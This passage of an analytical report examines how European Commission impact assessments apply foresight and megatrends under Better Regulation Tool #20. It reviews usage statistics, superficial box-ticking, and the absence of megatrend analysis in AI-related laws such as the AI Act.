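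The JRC's longer reports fill part of the gap. The *Generative AI Outlook Report* (Abendroth Dias, Arias Cabarcos and colleagues, 2025), published five months before the update, names agentic AI as an emerging trend, along with systems that reason better and systems that combine text, images and sound. It connects these trends with problems of accountability and governance. It predicts that search engines will move towards an "agentic" future in which AI acts for its users, and suggests that the spread of reasoning systems could lead towards "generalised intelligence". It also warns that people may lose technical skills as AI takes over more reasoning, and that the tools for explaining a model's decisions have problems with accuracy and reliability. These points all concern human control, and the JRC could have summarised them in a sentence or two for the Hub.

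The JRC's 2026 publications have narrower subjects. *The adoption of Generative AI in EU public administrations* (Mikalef, Medaglia and colleagues, 2026) is about how individuals and organisations in government take up the technology. *Fractured reality*, which Knowledge4Policy announced in April 2026, covers the influence of digital technology on democracy and adds to the entry's brief mention of misinformation.

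Readers of the entry may never find these reports. The Commission's older reading list began with AI, including the JRC's *Artificial Intelligence: A European perspective* from 2018. The related reading under the current text consists of a report on online citizen debates and a project that supports the European Innovation Council.

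## Megatrends in Commission impact assessments since 2021

The Commission publishes its impact assessments, whereas workshops leave few public records. In an impact assessment, officials define a problem, compare policy options and estimate their effects before the Commission proposes a major measure. Since late 2021, the Commission has told these officials to consider megatrends and has referred them to the Hub.

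### How foresight entered the rules

The Commission has used impact assessments since 2002. The department in charge of a policy drafts the assessment and sends it to the Regulatory Scrutiny Board, a nine-member body inside the Commission that includes four outside experts. The Board judges the evidence and the reasoning but not the political aim, and if its opinion is negative, it returns the draft for revision. The whole process takes about a year and a half on average, according to *Evidence-informed policymaking* (Miller, Danilaviciute and colleagues, 2024).

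In 2019, Commission President Ursula von der Leyen made one of her vice-presidents responsible for foresight, and in 2020 the Commission added foresight to the Board's mandate. The Commission announced, in questions and answers republished by EUbusiness, that the evidence for major initiatives should include foresight. In *What is the role of foresight in impact assessment?*, Radaelli and Taffoni (2022) thought foresight suited the period well because the EU's programmes for recovery and for the digital and ecological transition were all forward-looking.

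In April 2021 the Commission announced a reform of Better Regulation, its rules for preparing and reviewing laws. In November it issued revised guidelines and a revised Toolbox, the accompanying manual. The new requirements for officials were to use foresight, offset new administrative costs, check that a measure does no significant environmental harm, and consider whether it works digitally by default.

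### What Tool #20 asks officials to do

The European Commission's *'Better regulation' toolbox* (2023) devotes four of its more than 600 pages to foresight. This chapter, Tool #20, states that "impact assessments should take account of megatrends" and sets out three steps for doing so. Officials may add scenarios, but the Commission warns that these take a lot of time to design and suggests reusing existing ones.

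1. Officials identify the relevant megatrends and consider how each could affect the policy problem as it develops.
2. They work out which aspects of the problem would change and which groups would feel it most. They turn the results into key challenges and adapt the policy's objectives.
3. They design options that meet these challenges and look for weaknesses in the other options. They also consider whether an option could itself influence a megatrend.

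If an assessment of rules for AI agents assumes that agents will spread quickly, but one of the options would slow their spread in Europe, officials have to revise the assumption for that option.

In a footnote, the European Commission recommends a half-day megatrends workshop "if time and other resources allow". It suggests inviting four to eight colleagues from related fields, and possibly outside experts. Ideally they meet before the department writes the instructions for external studies or plans its modelling. This timing is sensible because a department can't easily add a new question once a contractor has started work.

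Tool #20 also includes a table that briefly summarises each of the Hub's fourteen megatrends. The technology summary mentions new scientific discoveries and changes in production, management and governance, but neither it nor the rest of the chapter mentions AI.

The table in the July 2023 edition of the Toolbox no longer matches the Hub. It puts the growth of the consumer class by 2030 at 2 billion people, while the Hub puts it at 1.3 billion. Both give about the same expected total, so they differ only in the starting point, probably because the Toolbox figure is older. An official who copied that figure today would overstate the remaining growth by more than half. The Hub seems to have had the lower figure since January 2023, so the Toolbox may already have been out of date when the Commission published this edition.

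The Commission also calls one megatrend "diversifying inequalities" in the Toolbox and "widening inequalities" on the Hub. These titles mean different things, since new kinds of inequality can appear without the gap between rich and poor growing. Tool #20 links to the Hub, where readers can find the current wording.

### How binding the requirement is

The word "should" gives departments a lot of discretion. In the Toolbox, the European Commission describes many of the tools as advisory and tells officials to use them "selectively and with common sense". Under Tool #20, officials should consider their findings "in a proportionate way", so a small technical change needs less analysis than a major law. Miller and colleagues, citing Anghel's work for the European Parliament's research service, conclude that departments can decide whether to use foresight without having to justify their choice.

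The research service has since described the duty more strictly. According to Anglmayer, Capdevila Penalva and colleagues (2025), in *Quality analysis of European Commission impact assessments*, assessments since 2022 should systematically consider long-term developments, especially for major initiatives and "policy areas subject to rapid structural change", which clearly include AI.

In practice, the pressure to consider megatrends comes from the Board, which may comment on foresight in its opinions. If an opinion is "positive with reservations", the department has to amend the draft before the proposal can proceed. A department can leave out megatrends, but it risks having to add them later.

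### How often impact assessments use foresight

The available figures come from the Parliament's research service, the Board, and Miller and colleagues at the ZOE Institute for Future-fit Economies in Cologne.

| What was counted | Period | Result | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assessments that mention "foresight" at least once | 2022 and 2023 | 44 of 122 (36%) | Miller and colleagues |
| Assessments that mention foresight, by year | 2020 to 2022 | About a quarter each year | Anghel, cited by Miller and colleagues |
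| Assessments that mention foresight, by year | 2023 | Nearly half | Anghel, cited by Miller and colleagues |
| First drafts that consider foresight adequately, where relevant | 2023 | 55% | Regulatory Scrutiny Board, cited by Miller and colleagues |
| Later drafts that consider foresight adequately, where relevant | 2023 | 67% | Regulatory Scrutiny Board, cited by Miller and colleagues |

The figures for mentions are consistent. The Board examined 70 draft assessments in 2022 and 50 in 2023. A quarter of the 2022 drafts and nearly half of the 2023 drafts add up to roughly 42, close to the 44 that Miller and colleagues counted.

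Mentions did not increase in 2022, the first year in which Tool #20 applied, probably because officials had started most of that year's assessments before the tool existed. They rose in 2023, when one would expect an increase if the reform had worked.

The Regulatory Scrutiny Board judges whether a draft considers foresight adequately, which is a stricter test than a word count. According to its *RSB Annual Report 2023* (2024), the share of first drafts that were adequate in this respect rose by nine percentage points from 2022, which puts the 2022 figure at about 46%. The share was another twelve points higher at the interservice consultation, when other departments comment on the revised text.

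This second increase is some evidence that the Board's feedback works, but not the proof that Miller and colleagues say it is, because only 28 of the 50 assessments had completed the consultation by the end of 2023. The Board had given 21 of the 50 a negative first opinion, and those drafts take longer to return. The 28 may therefore have included a larger share of drafts that were good from the start, in which case part of the increase is not due to the Board's comments.

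Anglmayer and colleagues extended the research service's review to November 2024. They report "a growing number" of references to foresight and megatrends but give no percentage. Only six of the 143 assessments they reviewed date from 2024, because the Commission's term was ending. A percentage for that year would therefore mean little.

It is also unclear how many assessments used foresight thoroughly. Miller and colleagues report that nine considered it in several parts of the text, especially in both the problem definition and the policy options. Anghel reports that nine were supported by dedicated foresight studies. The two counts may match by coincidence, or Miller and colleagues may have misread the original.

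These figures cover foresight in general, so none of them measures use of the Hub. They include assessments that only quote one sentence from the Commission's annual foresight report, but leave out those prepared using the megatrend cards if the text doesn't contain the word "foresight".

### Which assessments use the Hub

The best evidence that the Hub is used in lawmaking comes from Anglmayer and colleagues, who found that when officials consider megatrends relevant, they typically work with one or more of the Hub's fourteen. Their examples are the impact assessments on revising EU medicines law, settling consumer disputes out of court, and the maximum weights and dimensions of lorries and other road vehicles.

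They also praise the assessments on driving licences and on counting greenhouse gas emissions from transport, both of which have a subchapter on foresight. Three of these five examples concern transport, which fits Anghel's finding that practice varies greatly between departments.

None of Anglmayer and colleagues' examples is a law on AI. They don't present their examples as a complete list, and they reviewed only 143 of the 203 assessments from the period, so the Hub may have informed other assessments. But there is no documented case of officials using the technology entry to prepare AI rules.

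The Commission published its impact assessment for the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, with the proposal in April 2021, about seven months before Tool #20. The Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states, later added rules for general-purpose AI models such as those behind ChatGPT. Either institution could have assessed the effects of this large amendment, but Miller and colleagues report that the Parliament assessed no amendments in its 2019–2024 term and that the Council has never assessed any. The rules for the most advanced models therefore seem to have become law without an impact assessment of their own. Tool #20 could not have prevented this, because it applies only to the Commission.

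The Commission published its assessment for the directive on platform work, which covers how algorithms manage workers, in December 2021. Miller and colleagues criticise it because it names no time horizon and treats annual costs and benefits as constant. A megatrends check should question that assumption, since the number of people managed by software could change a great deal within ten years. The officials had little chance to do such a check because the assessment came out only weeks after Tool #20.

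### Why much of the use is superficial

Miller and colleagues interviewed 20 officials and other experts and studied the assessments. They conclude that most assessments that mention foresight treat it almost as a "box-ticking exercise". The texts seldom explain what kind of foresight exercise took place, who took part or what it added to the conclusions. Officials often did no foresight work on their own subject and only cited the annual foresight report in one section.

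Anglmayer and colleagues note that foresight appears most often in the problem definition, which was already one of the strongest sections in the impact assessments they reviewed, averaging 3.6 out of 5. The range of options was among the weakest, at 3.2. The Board also found in 2023 that some departments offered too few feasible options or designed them to support the one they preferred. Foresight could help officials develop options, because a different future may call for a different policy, but they rarely use it this way.

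Miller and colleagues give several reasons. Some departments have nobody trained in foresight, and many officials believe an exercise has to be perfect to be useful. Many officials also work on contracts of at most six years, and this turnover makes it harder to build experience. The annual reports are easy to cite but too general to show what could disrupt a particular policy. Some departments take "long term" to mean only three or four years, a period in which most megatrends would hardly be visible.

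Lack of time is another of their reasons. It is convincing for scenarios but not for the megatrends workshop, which takes four to eight people half a day. That adds up to two to four working days in a process that lasts about a year and a half. Miller and colleagues report successful trials of half-day megatrends workshops in some departments, although they don't say what the workshops changed. Lack of skills and force of habit are more likely obstacles.

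The timing of the Board's review may make the problem worse, because the Board issues its opinion when the draft is finished and the external studies are usually complete. A department told then that foresight is missing can easily add a paragraph on megatrends, but it is unlikely to start again with new options. The Board also meets departments earlier to advise them, when a workshop could still make a difference, but it held only 18 of these meetings in 2023.

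The most successful use of foresight in an impact assessment drew on a 2020 JRC study of the raw materials Europe needs for strategic technologies, not on the megatrends. Officials later used the study throughout the assessment for the Critical Raw Materials Act, from the political context to the options, and again in an assessment on vehicle recycling. It answered a specific question that several departments had, whereas the fourteen megatrend summaries are too general to do so.

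### The proposal for a minimum check

As a remedy, Miller and colleagues outline a megatrends check that could one day become the minimum for every impact assessment. It combines the JRC's workshop with the three steps of Tool #20. Officials use the workshop's mapping step to select megatrends, then ask what could happen if future decisions ignored them and what they could achieve by taking them into account. After the workshop's remaining steps, officials develop options, test them for weak points and ask how each option might affect the megatrends.

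These last questions would address the main weakness of current practice by requiring officials to connect megatrends to their options. But the check keeps the workshop's selection rule, so officials assessing an AI law could still drop the technology megatrend at the first step.

Miller and colleagues don't want the Commission to impose the check now. They argue that officials already face a growing list of tests and that more obligations would overburden them, often where a test isn't needed. They would rather start with training and informal experiments, and set a minimum standard once foresight is more common. The Board could then judge the quality of the methods. Until then, they suggest reserving thorough foresight for policies with long-lasting effects, a wide range of possible outcomes or hard-to-reverse consequences. They give AI regulation as an example of a policy with a wide range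 of possible outcomes, and recommend examining both the best and the worst cases.

This position is reasonable, because a universal check would probably produce more of the superficial paragraphs that Miller and colleagues complain about. The Commission could ask for something smaller, such as one sentence in each assessment on how the megatrends changed the options. It would be acceptable to answer that they changed nothing for a law on lorry dimensions, but the Board would have good reason to question that answer for a law on AI.

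### Whether the rules changed in 2025 or 2026

The guidelines had not changed in 2025 as of November, when JESC still gave November 2021 as the date of their latest revision. The Toolbox has changed since its July 2023 edition. In the European Commission's online list of tools, as of August 2026, the chapter on competitiveness has a new title and three groups of chapters are marked as having updated content. Tool #20 is in one of these groups and has kept its title. The Commission doesn't give dates in the list or say which tools it rewrote, so officials should check the current text of Tool #20 before relying on the 2023 wording.

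The political setting has changed more clearly since a new Commission took office in December 2024. Glenn Micallef, the commissioner for intergenerational fairness, youth, culture and sport, is responsible for foresight. Another commissioner, Valdis Dombrovskis, is in charge of simplifying EU rules, and adding a compulsory step to impact assessments would be hard to reconcile with that task.

### Uses outside impact assessments

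Tool #20 also covers evaluations, in which the Commission examines how well an existing law works. In an evaluation, officials should ask whether the law will stay relevant. In 2023, the Regulatory Scrutiny Board found that some evaluations had not adequately examined future needs, and it recommended using foresight to fix this. In training slides on the reform, the European Institute of Public Administration (EIPA) adds a third use at the very start of policymaking, where the annual foresight report is meant to influence the Commission's agenda.

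The 2021 annual report relied heavily on megatrends. The FUTURES project's summary of it, *2021 Strategic Foresight Report*, describes an analysis of the main global megatrends that will affect the EU and mentions changes in climate, digital technologies and geopolitics. One of the report's megatrends combines digital hyperconnectivity with technological transformation, which is almost the title of the Hub's technology entry. Since officials tend to cite the annual reports in their impact assessments, the Hub's ideas may also reach the assessments indirectly, in an even more general form.

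In questions and answers published in 2023, the Commission said that its foresight work had supported the European Chips Act and the Critical Raw Materials Act. The JRC's study supports the claim about raw materials. The claim about the Chips Act cannot be checked against an impact assessment, because the Commission proposed that law in 2022 without one.

The Greek government's foresight site has the same technology list as the JRC's 2019 page, which suggests that national governments use the Hub's texts too.
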